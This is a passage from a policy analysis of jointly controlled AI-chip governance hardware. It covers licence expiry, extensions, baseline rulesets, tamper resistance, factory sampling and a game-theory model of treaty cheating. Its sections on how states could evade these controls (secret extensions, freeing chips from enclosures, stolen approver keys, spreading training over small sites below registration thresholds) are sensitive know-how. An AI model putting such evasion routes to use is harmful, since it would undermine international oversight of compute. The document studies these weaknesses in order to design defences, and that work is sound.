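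The ten-minute updates that Dalrymple wants for AI emergencies would take effect much faster, but ten minutes is too short for a courier to deliver an approval on a storage device, so isolated data centres would need a permanent connection. If the five approvers in the illustration each still missed 5% of renewals, even a three-of-five rule would fail about 61 times a year.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that such data centres could use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, to receive licences without letting secrets leak out. This would work for licences that approvers broadcast, but not for Petrie's main off-switch design, because each security block first has to send out a fresh random number for the approver to sign.

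For those off-switches, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, long enough to restore communication by another route. But the blocks lose their allowance when the power fails, so if a storm cut both the electricity and the network, the chips could not restart when the electricity returned, however long their licences were meant to last.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that approvers could shorten the interval in a crisis, but the shorter interval would itself arrive in an update. If the crisis began just after most chips had installed a three-month update, owners could wait nearly three months before accepting the new one.

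Spreading out the expiry dates would make both accidental and deliberate shutdowns more gradual. If equal numbers of 90-day licences expired each day, ten days without approvals would stop about 11% of the chips, and operators could move their most urgent work to the rest. A deliberate shutdown would take 45 days to reach half the chips. Staggering the licences wouldn't help with a ruleset that expired everywhere on the same date.

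### Extending the old rules

Longer licences delay a deadlock but do not resolve it. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose lifetime extension, in which a signed message keeps the current ruleset valid after its expiry date. An extension would need fewer signatures than a new ruleset, perhaps a majority or only one.

Suppose version 5 of a ruleset expires on March 31, all five approvers must sign version 6, and government C rejects it. Without an extension, every chip locks on April 1, so C can demand large concessions in the last week of March. If one signature is enough for an extension, government A can keep version 5 in force until the end of June. C can then still block the new rules, but it can't stop anyone's chips by refusing to sign.

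Under a majority requirement, a large enough group of approvers could still stop the chips by withholding approval. With five approvers, any three could block an extension. With three, any two could block it and use the threat of a shutdown to make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if the two used it to obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

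Single-signature extensions would keep bad rules in force as well as good ones. If researchers found that version 5's training cap was far too high, a government that profited from the cap could veto version 6 and then extend version 5 every three months on its own. One possible safeguard is to require one signature for the first extension, two for the second and three for the third. Negotiators would then have six months after the original expiry date before an extension needed a majority.

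### Secret extensions

Extensions would also let an approver cheat. Aarne and Petrie imagine that all the approvers sign a stricter ruleset after learning of a new risk, but one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset. It uses the extension in some of its own data centres, while its rivals' chips follow the stricter rules. The chips running on the extension cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

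Requiring more signatures makes it harder to issue an extension secretly but easier to block a legitimate one. If an extension needs signatures from k of five approvers, secretly issuing one takes k approvers and blocking a legitimate one takes 6 − k. A single approver could therefore issue an extension secretly if k = 1, or block any extension if k = 5. Setting k at three means that either abuse takes three approvers, which is the best balance for five approvers with equal votes.

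Aarne and Petrie also suggest checking firmware versions by attestation and preventing rollback. A government could still move some chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit, and those chips would never have to attest.

The most technical remedy proposed is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that controls what the approver can sign. The processor would keep a record and put a serial number or time stamp on each update or extension. After signing version 6 for April to June, it would not sign an extension of version 5 for the same months.

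This works only if the approver has no copy of the key outside such a device. But approvers need backups in case they lose a key, and a backup device with no record of the first device's signatures could sign a conflicting extension. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such a system to further research.

Requiring publication could expose a secret extension even if nothing prevented approvers from issuing it. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests that chips could require proof that approvers had published their signatures on a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers and very hard to alter. He proposes this for weekly permissions that would work on every chip. If extensions had to meet the same condition, other governments would see any that an approver issued improperly. Owners who hadn't yet installed the stricter ruleset could also use the extension, which would reduce the cheater's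 advantage, while rollback protection would keep everyone else on the stricter rules.

### Baseline rulesets

A chip that loses its approval could also fall back to a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of permissions that approvers can't revoke. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The ruleset would let people keep doing some kinds of computing no matter how the approvers voted.

The baseline could allow any work on a small cluster. The chips would have to confirm the cluster's size and check that its outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger one. For example, a cluster of 64 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 12 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Petrie and colleagues suggest a limit near the computing power that malicious users could get from unrestricted chips anyway.

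A developer might train many small models separately and combine them into a larger system. The chips couldn't easily detect this because the models would exchange little data. Petrie and colleagues expect the small size of each model to restrict how capable the whole system could become, so a cautious limit could still be useful.

The baseline could also allow specific jobs on clusters of any size, if approvers had already signed them as safe. A hospital could then keep using its approved scan-reading model throughout a dispute. A bank that retrains its fraud detector every week would benefit less, because each new version would need a signature.

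If approvers signed the most popular models, most chips that only run finished models could operate without a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that users might then apply for licences only to develop new systems. A missed renewal would interrupt research but leave many services running.

Approvers couldn't withdraw permission if someone later discovered a dangerous use for an approved model. They would also have to decide carefully who could grant this permission, because a state that could approve its own workloads could use the baseline to escape the international rules.

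Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler fallback that partly slows the chip, but find it hard to choose the right speed. Approvers lose much of their influence if the chip stays too fast, and the owner is hardly better off than with no fallback if it becomes too slow. Approvers also couldn't force owners to install repairs to the baseline, so an owner who found a flaw in it might let the chip's licence expire on purpose.

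A baseline ruleset that covered most ordinary services would make lifetime extensions less necessary. Aarne and Petrie think it would also make states more willing to give up a veto over new rulesets, since they could fall back to the baseline if they disliked the new rules. But they expect that major states would still refuse to risk losing access to advanced AI research indefinitely. They also consider baseline rulesets very hard to implement in early flexHEGs, so the first jointly controlled chips might have to do without one.

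### Separate rules for research and deployment

If the veto applied only to research chips, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, approvers could stop new development while service chips kept working under a baseline ruleset that prevents research. Licences could also last for different periods, perhaps a week for research chips and 90 days for service chips that needed one.

The chips would have to enforce the division between services and research. If a service chip could run any program, its owner could switch it to research during a shutdown. Limiting it to signed models would prevent that, although those models could still produce training data for other chips. Companies would lose some flexibility, because they often move chips between research and services as demand changes. A defence ministry that kept adapting its models during a war wouldn't fit neatly into either group.

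Owners would have an incentive to register extra chips for services, to protect them from a refusal. They would have to give up using those chips for research, but an owner that doubted the restrictions would work might not see this as much of a loss.

### An approver that has freed its own chips

A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the controls could veto looser rules for other states. Aarne and Petrie point out that it could also disable those states' chips by refusing to sign any update.

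Suppose five states each have 200,000 chips, every state must sign each update, and state E has secretly freed its chips from this requirement. E refuses to sign the next update, perhaps citing a new safety concern. When the current ruleset expires, the other four states' 800,000 chips stop working, and E's share of the working chips rises from a fifth to all of them.

Single-signature or majority extensions would prevent this shutdown, since E couldn't block them alone. The five states would still be on unequal terms, because the other four states' chips would follow rules that E's chips ignored, and E could veto looser rules unless a supermajority could pass them. A baseline ruleset would protect many services but leave E as the only state able to do large-scale research.

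If a state refuses approval in good faith, its own chips should stop too, and other states can check whether they have. Ansari rates electricity monitoring as usable now for rough detection of large computing clusters, and notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. If E's data centres were still using full power a week after the ruleset expired, E's stated concern for safety would be hard to believe.

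The check would be less useful if a baseline ruleset let service chips keep running, because electricity use alone doesn't show what kind of work they are doing. E could also shut down its declared data centres and use freed chips in a hidden one.

Long lifetimes would help the other states here, although they are a drawback when approvers want to stop dangerous research quickly. With up to 90 days before their chips stopped, the states could demand inspections, try to negotiate a different approval rule or look for the flaw that E had used. If the lifetime were ten minutes, their chips would stop before their governments could meet.

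## Whether jointly controlled chips would resist the states that own them

A signature rule binds a state only while the state's own chips keep checking signatures. A government that can remove or spoof the check can run its chips as it likes, however many approvals the rule requires, and it still keeps its vote on authorizing everyone else's chips.

### Why a state is a harder opponent than a smuggler

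A state that has joined an agreement may already have thousands of chips in its own data centres, whereas a smuggler has to obtain chips illegally, keep them hidden and find someone who can unlock them. The state can also buy more chips to practise on, and its intelligence agencies may employ specialists in defeating security equipment.

Petrie and Aarne compare how many people each kind of cheating could involve. A company deceiving its own regulator would probably rely on a few trusted employees, since any employee who knew might report it (though dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud). A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret effort, or thousands if it broke the agreement openly.

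How many chips a state could free from joint control depends on the type of attack. A firmware flaw may be hard to find, but a state that found one could exploit it on every chip it owns at little extra cost. A physical attack has to succeed on each chip separately, and Ansari argues that modifying thousands of chips this way is economically implausible even for a highly capable state.

Petrie and Aarne are less certain. They say the answer depends on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost of each modification. Suppose a state has 100 teams that each attempt one chip per working day, and 80% of attempts succeed. In 250 working days, the teams would free 20,000 chips, enough for the 72-day training run in the earlier example. If each attempt took a month, they would free only 960 chips a year. Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device is difficult to estimate even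 for the best current enclosures.

Ansari is more worried about a state that inserts a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run could then carry it. Petrie and Aarne point out that states subject to the agreement may also help design the device. This would give them an opportunity to insert such a weakness.

### Detecting an attack or disabling the chip

Ansari concludes that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. When the attacker is a state, he considers it enough that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of cheating.

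This standard suits agreements that rely on attestation, because a state that wants others to believe its attestations has to avoid being caught tampering. But evidence of tampering does little to stop a state that has decided to break the agreement openly. An operating licence is meant to stop the chips even then, and Petrie and Aarne rely for this on secure enclosures that disable a chip when someone breaks in.

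Enclosures that respond to tampering already protect some small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Engineers would have to adapt such enclosures to the shape and heat of AI chips.

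Jointly controlled chips might not be strong enough to resist the states that own them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

### How ready the parts are

Ansari's 20 mechanisms don't include tamper protection as a separate item, but several of them depend on it. These are his ratings from April 2026:

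| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres and factories | Currently deployable |
| Attestation using commercial security features | Near-term |
| Attestation that would resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Metering of operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG evidence about a chip's work | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the chip's circuits | Requires R&D |
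| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative |

The two attestation ratings differ because manufacturers didn't build existing security features to resist the chip's owner. Inspection is ready now, but it takes a lot of labour, and inspectors can't watch every chip continuously.

Ansari cites a 2024 CNAS report's estimates that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total.

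Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range with a different calculation. They estimate that adding a flexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If the work began in January 2027, the two estimates together would give a date between late 2030 and early 2035. Retrofitted devices could be ready sooner, but they might be easier for an attacker to disconnect from the chip.

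### How rival blocs could trust the same device

A strong enclosure also protects any backdoor inside it. Suppose bloc A designs and makes every guarantee processor, and the rules require signatures from both A and bloc B. B would then depend on A's hardware to enforce the requirement for B's signature. A hidden flaw could let A's chips accept a ruleset that B never signed, or let A shut down B's chips without permission. Petrie and Aarne also worry about sabotage that introduces small, unpredictable errors into a rival's AI work.

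Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to avoid relying on one bloc. The quickest is for all sides to review an existing design. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are possible starting points. Commercial designs are less suitable because manufacturers usually build them to withstand weaker attackers, rush their release and combine them with secret technology.

A review could still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Reviewing a published design also doesn't show that the finished chip matches it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments for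 AI governance. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the checks on reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure might make unauthorised changes easier to spot.

The blocs could instead design the device together from the beginning. Each side would have to justify every choice to engineers who suspected it of cheating, which would make it harder to introduce a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this may be particularly necessary for the secure enclosure. Engineers can mathematically check much of the logic in a finished processor design, but they have no equally reliable way to check physical defences.

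If the blocs can't work together, they could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification and put both in every device. All data would pass through both processors, and the device could lock whenever their outputs differed:

| Situation | A's processor | B's processor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message has enough valid signatures | Accepts | Accepts | Chip follows the message |
| Too few signatures, but A's processor has a backdoor | Accepts | Rejects | Device locks |
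| Enough signatures, but B's processor has a backdoor | Accepts | Rejects | Device locks |

A backdoor in one bloc's processor would not let that bloc approve a ruleset alone, but it could stop the chip by making the two processors disagree, and the device could not identify which one was at fault. The arrangement is therefore better at preventing unauthorised computing than at preventing sabotage.

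Ordinary faults would also cause more shutdowns. If each processor had a 1% chance of failing in a year, about 200 of 20,000 devices would fail with one processor each, and about 400 with two. Petrie and Aarne suggest that three processors could vote, with two deciding the outcome. That would reduce the number to about six, assuming independent failures. But if A's ally made the third processor, it and A's processor could outvote B's.

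In Aarne and Petrie's hypothetical example, duplication raises overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, or from $25 million to $50 million for 20,000 chips at $25,000 each. They chose the percentages to show that doubling a small overhead need not make a design too expensive. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might tolerate a 5% cost increase to satisfy regulations, and 20% if the project had high-level backing.

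The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted to protect the part that compares the two outputs. They could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want to make ones its rival couldn't open. Making each other's guarantee processors wouldn't work, because each bloc could hide a way to restrict its rival's chips in the processors it made.

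Countries outside both blocs could trust a device with two processors as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude. A secret agreement between the blocs would defeat the comparison between the processors, just as it could defeat a signature rule if the two blocs together held enough votes.

### Checking what the factory produces

Even a trusted design needs oversight during manufacture, because a factory could deviate from it in some devices. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, strict access controls and an on-site representative of each major bloc. Manufacturing machines could require authorisation from an international body before making a different processor design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and the finished devices would ship in tamper-evident packaging.

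Inspectors would also test a small random sample of finished devices much more thoroughly. They would try to make the devices misbehave, check that the tamper response works, and compare detailed images of the circuits with the approved design.

Suppose a production run contains 1,000 compromised devices, and each device has a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection. The chance that inspectors select none of the compromised devices is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. They therefore have a 63% chance of selecting at least one. (Aarne and Petrie give the same 63%, but their footnote labels the formula as the chance of selecting none.)

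| Compromised devices | Chance of selecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The sample is much more likely to reveal a compromised cluster than a single compromised device. A state would need thousands of altered chips to train a large model secretly, but it might need only one to steal a model, and that chip would almost certainly not be in the sample.

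Inspectors could also miss an alteration in a device they select. Because detailed imaging is expensive, Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could limit it to some of the selected devices. If they imaged one in ten, their chance of imaging at least one of the 1,000 compromised devices would fall to 9.5%. With 20,000 compromised devices, it would be 86%. If an alteration doesn't show up in other tests, the proportion that inspectors image therefore matters more than the sampling rate.

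Randomly assigning finished devices to customers would make a compromised batch less useful. A state that had 1,000 devices altered and bought a tenth of all production would receive only about 100 of them, and the rest would go to other customers, who might examine them. Aarne and Petrie also suggest paying outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the oversight. They expect that even imperfect measures would make the factory a less attractive target than other parts of the system.

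However, comparing chips with an approved design can't reveal a flaw in the design itself. If one state had hidden a flaw there, every sampled chip would still match the design.

### Stolen approver keys

A state could also leave its chips untouched and attack the other approvers. Under a 7-of-10 rule, a state that is itself an approver would hold one key and need six more to sign secret permissions. If two allies lent it their keys, it would need to steal only four. The ten governments might also store their keys in the same type of device, and one flaw could then expose them all.

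Permissions made with stolen keys would pass every signature check, and an inspector who opened the chips would find nothing wrong. Other governments might discover the theft if an attestation listed a ruleset they had never approved. A state using stolen keys would therefore try to keep the affected chips away from inspectors and from anyone who could demand attestations.

A government might also fail to protect its key, or help someone steal it, so the approvers' security needs checking as well as the chips'. Governments may be reluctant to let rivals inspect how they store such valuable keys.

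### Older chips and secret production

These protections don't apply to chips that lack the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and every new chip had the mechanism from a certain date, older chips would provide 43% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three, even if none wore out.

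Existing chips' share would shrink, but their computing capacity wouldn't. A state that kept 20,000 of them working could still complete a 5 × 10²⁵-operation training run in 72 days. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, inspections of the data centres that hold them, and a recall of some for retrofitting. They also think most consumer graphics cards could be exempt, because a state or large company gathering enough of them for a major cluster would probably attract attention.

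They argue that an agreement may need to cover only the most advanced AI, since whoever has the most computing power can use it to defend against less capable models. This argument works better for an agreement that lets AI advance than for one that stops it, because older chips stay near the frontier for longer if governments slow the production of better ones.

A slowdown in AI progress also gives a cheating state more time to train a model. Rahman calculates that at AI's recent rate of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better technology. Under a very restrictive treaty, he estimates the limit would be about two years.

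A state could also make new chips without the mechanism. Secret production would be difficult because advanced chips need specialised factories and equipment. Aarne and Petrie want governments to register both and inspect them at random, and intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites. They acknowledge that it would be very hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre.

If a country with its own advanced chip industry openly made chips without the mechanism, the other states would have to negotiate or retaliate. Ansari warns that the opportunity to require these mechanisms may be closing, because China is investing heavily in domestic production and the most important mechanisms still need years of work.

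### Training spread over many sites

Older chips would be harder to find if their owner divided them among small sites, as in Rahman's simulation of low-communication training. Each simulated site had the computing power of at most 16 Nvidia H100s, which kept it below the proposed treaty's registration threshold. He allowed up to two years for the training.

| Training target (operations) | Sites | Hardware cost | Conventional training needed for an equally good model |
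|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

(His two-site example slightly exceeds its target.) Many states could easily afford the costs. But the last column shows that the largest run would produce a model only as good as one trained conventionally with about a fifth of the target computation, mainly because small sites lack the memory to train a large enough model. Passing a legal threshold this way is therefore easier than matching the best model the same amount of computing could produce.

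The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ target. The figures for the largest runs are therefore uncertain. Rahman also assumed that the developer had enough good training data and that all the sites finished each step on time.

Aarne and Petrie expect that flexHEGs could probably detect and prevent this kind of training on chips fitted with them. They would not cover older chips, secretly made chips or chips that a state had freed from their control. Rahman considers limits on the bandwidth available to sites used for such training largely ineffective. He also doubts that monitoring internet traffic would work, because the sites could disguise their messages as ordinary use. He favours chip tracking, whistleblowing and registering smaller clusters that have a lot of memory.

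### Lennart Heim's cautions

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, sees it as a particularly important means of governing AI. But Ansari cites several of his warnings about its limits and possible drawbacks.

Heim and his colleagues judged that a cloud company couldn't yet use trusted execution environments to verify detailed claims about a customer's work without directly seeing the customer's code or data, but that the technology was getting closer. Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor to address this problem. It would protect the owner's secrets only if it worked as promised, which makes trust in its manufacturer even more important.

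Heim and his colleagues also noted that a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold. FlexHEG logs could counter this by including the work done at every company, as long as all the chips involved had the mechanism.

Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and that central control could entrench existing inequalities of power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* partly answers these concerns with a figure from Heim's work with Konstantin Pilz. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules could leave almost all other computing alone. That would reassure someone worried about a phone or laptop, but not a university or small company that rents AI chips.

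## Whether governments and companies would accept joint control

Secure hardware would be of little use if the main chip-owning states refused to join an agreement on joint control. Each state would compare joint control with its current position, and some would have much more to lose than others.

### What each side would give up

The United States leads in AI and can now build larger training clusters or loosen its own rules whenever it likes. It would lose this freedom under jointly signed rulesets, because it would need other governments' signatures to raise a cap on training, even for chips in American data centres. It would probably also have to give up sole control of chip exports. China has little reason to limit its training while the US Commerce Department alone decides which American chips it may buy, so it would presumably want a say in those decisions in return.

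Congress has been moving away from joint control. Roll Call describes a second export bill, in the same Senate defence package as Cotton's, that would have American officials work with allies to keep chip-making equipment from adversaries. If an ally didn't impose the controls, its companies would face American ones instead. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes such equipment. Legislators willing to override an ally's export decisions seem unlikely to give a rival a vote on American chips.

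China would give up its independence from foreign-approved hardware, because its data centres, perhaps including military ones, would contain devices that accept new rules only with foreign signatures. It would also have to fit these devices to the chips it makes itself. Asia Times (2026) reported in July a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The commentators were discussing restrictions imposed by the United States rather than rules China had signed. But a domestic chip industry would also protect China if a joint agreement collapsed, so China would be unlikely to stop building one.

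A lagging state that accepted joint control would get some influence over the leader's AI development without having to catch up first. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also suggest giving states subsidised access to advanced models in exchange for not developing their own. That offer would suit a small state better than China, which already has companies building advanced models.

Chipmakers would risk losing their customers' trust, because customers would have to accept that a group of governments, some perhaps hostile to their own, could change what their chips do. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether even the controls in the Chip Security Act would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. Joint approval might reassure a customer who distrusts the US government, but a Japanese bank that is comfortable with American controls might object to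 giving China a vote.

AI developers could gain more from joint control than chipmakers. A developer that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken might welcome limits that also bind its competitors.

Companies might also accept the device before they accept joint control. Petrie and colleagues allow for the chip's owner to set the ruleset, so a company could begin with a device it controls. But before buying one, it would want to know who could later transfer that control to governments.

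### When breaking an agreement would pay

Two states might both prefer an agreement to a race but still expect the agreement to fail, because each could gain by secretly breaking it. Aarne and Petrie model this problem as a simple game between two rival blocs. Each bloc either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it, for example by training a forbidden model. When the other bloc discovers the breach, it abandons the agreement too, and both race.

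The game uses four quantities:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race. If it is 2, winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both blocs, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the bloc that breaks the agreement first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe.

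Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. A bloc that breaks the agreement therefore gains something only if the race avoids a catastrophe and that bloc wins it. Multiplying the value of winning by these two chances gives its average payoff. Cooperation holds if the payoff is less than the 1 that the bloc already has:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The first two terms come to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the agreement holds as long as P(W|D), a bloc's chance of winning if it cheats, is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74.

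If U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is still 0.1, the first two terms come to 1.8 and the threshold falls to 0.56, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to U(W), and add that a P(doom) of about a third would offset the higher value of winning and bring the threshold back to about 0.75.

The same formula gives these thresholds for P(W|D):

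| Value of winning, U(W) | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Aarne and Petrie emphasise that even a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement. But when U(W), the value of winning the race, is 1.5, removing that risk only lowers the probability of winning that a bloc would need to justify cheating from 0.74 to 0.67. Most of the stability in their main example comes from the fear of losing the race, since a bloc that cheats gives up a certain payoff of 1 for a gamble that may leave it with 0.

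### How suspicion could end an agreement

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating makes sense only if each can count on the other. In the main example, if both blocs race from the start with equal chances, each has an expected payoff of 1.35 × 0.5 = 0.675, compared with 1 if they cooperate. A bloc that keeps the agreement while its rival breaks it does even worse. If the rival's chance of winning is 0.7, the bloc that kept the agreement has an expected payoff of only 1.35 × 0.3, or about 0.41.

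A bloc might therefore cheat just because it suspects its rival of cheating. Suppose it has to choose without knowing what its rival is doing, and that the two have equal chances if both cheat. With a P(W|D) of 0.7, it does better to cheat if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival is cheating. If quicker detection lowered P(W|D) to 0.55, that threshold would rise to about 79%. Quick detection makes an agreement more stable by reducing both the reward for cheating and the fear of a rival's cheating.

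In an interview that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote, Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider pausing advanced AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

### How far to trust the model

U(W) is the hardest number to justify. Aarne and Petrie estimate it at between 2 and 10 for states that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and close to 1 for states that mainly wanted to keep what they had. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. With a value of 5, a bloc with an even chance of winning would race despite a 30% risk of catastrophe.

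For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They raise the figure to 10% because respondents were allowing for possible cooperation between states and probably weren't counting lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers. A government will act on its own estimate of the danger, even though 10% may be a fair one. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026, although he added that it needed careful watching.

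The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a nuclear war, though Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. With U(W) at 2, the threshold would fall from 0.56 to 0.48, and a bloc would then race even if moving first gave it no advantage.

Cooperation may also be worth less than the model assumes. Aarne and Petrie suppose that an agreement both sides keep would avoid the major risks. If such an agreement still left a 5% chance of catastrophe, perhaps because of hidden chips outside both governments' control, keeping it would be worth 0.95 and the main threshold would fall to 0.70.

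The paper also contains an algebraic mistake. According to the paper, cooperation is stable whatever the chance of winning if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), but the correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W). The two agree only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 3, the published threshold is one-third and the correct one is two-thirds. The mistake doesn't affect the 0.74 in the main example. Aarne and Petrie doubt that any such condition is realistic, because a state that was sure of winning could give up some of its lead to make the race safer.

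Real violations would be less clear-cut than those in the game. A state might refuse one inspection, or research how to defeat the devices without actually doing so. The agreement would be fragile if every such act ended it, but ignoring them all would encourage more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could regain some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. If its rivals had found a secret data centre, though, they would still wonder whether there were others.

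### Why the leader might not join

A state that is ahead in the race has less reason to join an agreement because it is more likely to win. Aarne and Petrie argue that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values for the other quantities. With the values in their main example, it wouldn't, because racing would be worth 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. To join, the leader would have to think the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or value winning at less than about 1.39.

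The lagging bloc could also offer concessions, perhaps better trade terms, to make the agreement worth more to the leader. In this example, the concessions would need to raise the agreement's value to the leader by just over 8%. Negotiators could not measure that percentage, and the leader could exaggerate its chances of winning to ask for more.

### Enforcing rules or only checking conduct

How much a cheater could gain would depend partly on whether the chips enforced a jointly signed ruleset or only provided evidence of the work they had done. If they only provided evidence, states would have to retaliate against violations themselves, most likely by dropping the limits too.

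Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it could deal with the risks that led states to sign it. Nothing in the chips would stop a state from breaking the agreement, but its rivals would be free to lift their own limits as soon as they discovered the breach, so the cheater would have little time to get ahead.

Under an enforced ruleset, a state that had secretly unlocked its chips could race ahead until its rivals loosened the rules or unlocked their own. Suppose the first cheater's chance of winning is 0.55 under verification and 0.85 under an enforced ruleset. With the other values from the main example, cheating would be worth 0.74 under verification and 1.15 under the ruleset, so it would be worthwhile only under the ruleset. The probabilities are invented, but a flaw that unlocked thousands of chips at once could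 plausibly make a difference this large.

A serious weakness of verification alone is that, if the agreement collapsed, every member could immediately use its large numbers of unrestricted chips for work the agreement had forbidden. Aarne and Petrie expect this could start an extremely rapid and dangerous race. In their model, the danger makes the agreement more stable, because a higher P(doom) makes cheating less attractive. That is reassuring only if leaders recognise the danger and don't abandon the agreement over a false alarm.

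Enforcement would be better than detection if a short violation could do irreversible harm. For example, a state might need only a few hours of forbidden computing to gain a decisive advantage or cause a disaster, and detection would then come too late. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie didn't consider this scenario particularly plausible, assuming that states could check compliance almost in real time.

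Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse put much more weight on prevention. They argue that an effective system has to block violations because penalties could be pointless after a catastrophe. Ammann worked on the flexHEG reports, so even the design's supporters differ on this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also favours the ability to enforce. It argues that licensing systems would encourage countries to cooperate by making each more confident that the others are complying.

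Much of this disagreement depends on how well the hardware resists tampering. If states couldn't defeat the enforcement, cheating would be a minor concern, and locked chips would give each side more confidence than reports from unlocked ones. But Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, which makes verification the safer choice for an early agreement.

Enforcement is also limited to what people can write as a rule. Aarne and Petrie point out that misuse often depends on what someone does with the result of a computation, which the chip can't see. They suggest having chips refuse to train the most dangerous kinds of model, and having developers share verifiable safety test results for other powerful models.

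Companies and governments might find verification easier to accept because it wouldn't give anyone a new power to restrict a chip. But Aarne and Petrie think a mature enforced ruleset might allow most AI chips to go largely untracked and uninspected, since the chips themselves would block forbidden work. A company that feared inspectors more than restrictions might prefer such a ruleset.

Joint approval could still be useful if the chips only provided evidence. A government that could sign new firmware on its own might install a version that produced false reports, and requiring several governments' signatures would prevent this. If the firmware didn't expire, none of those governments could stop a chip by refusing to sign. Accepting this arrangement would be a much smaller concession for a state than giving others a say over which computations it may run.

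### The objection that the control is itself a vulnerability

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) raises an objection that applies to both kinds of agreement. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, considers on-chip controls as a way to govern AI within the United States. The one benefit he sees is that detecting malicious uses of AI on the chip itself would relieve developers who publish their models of a duty they can't carry out, which is to monitor their users.

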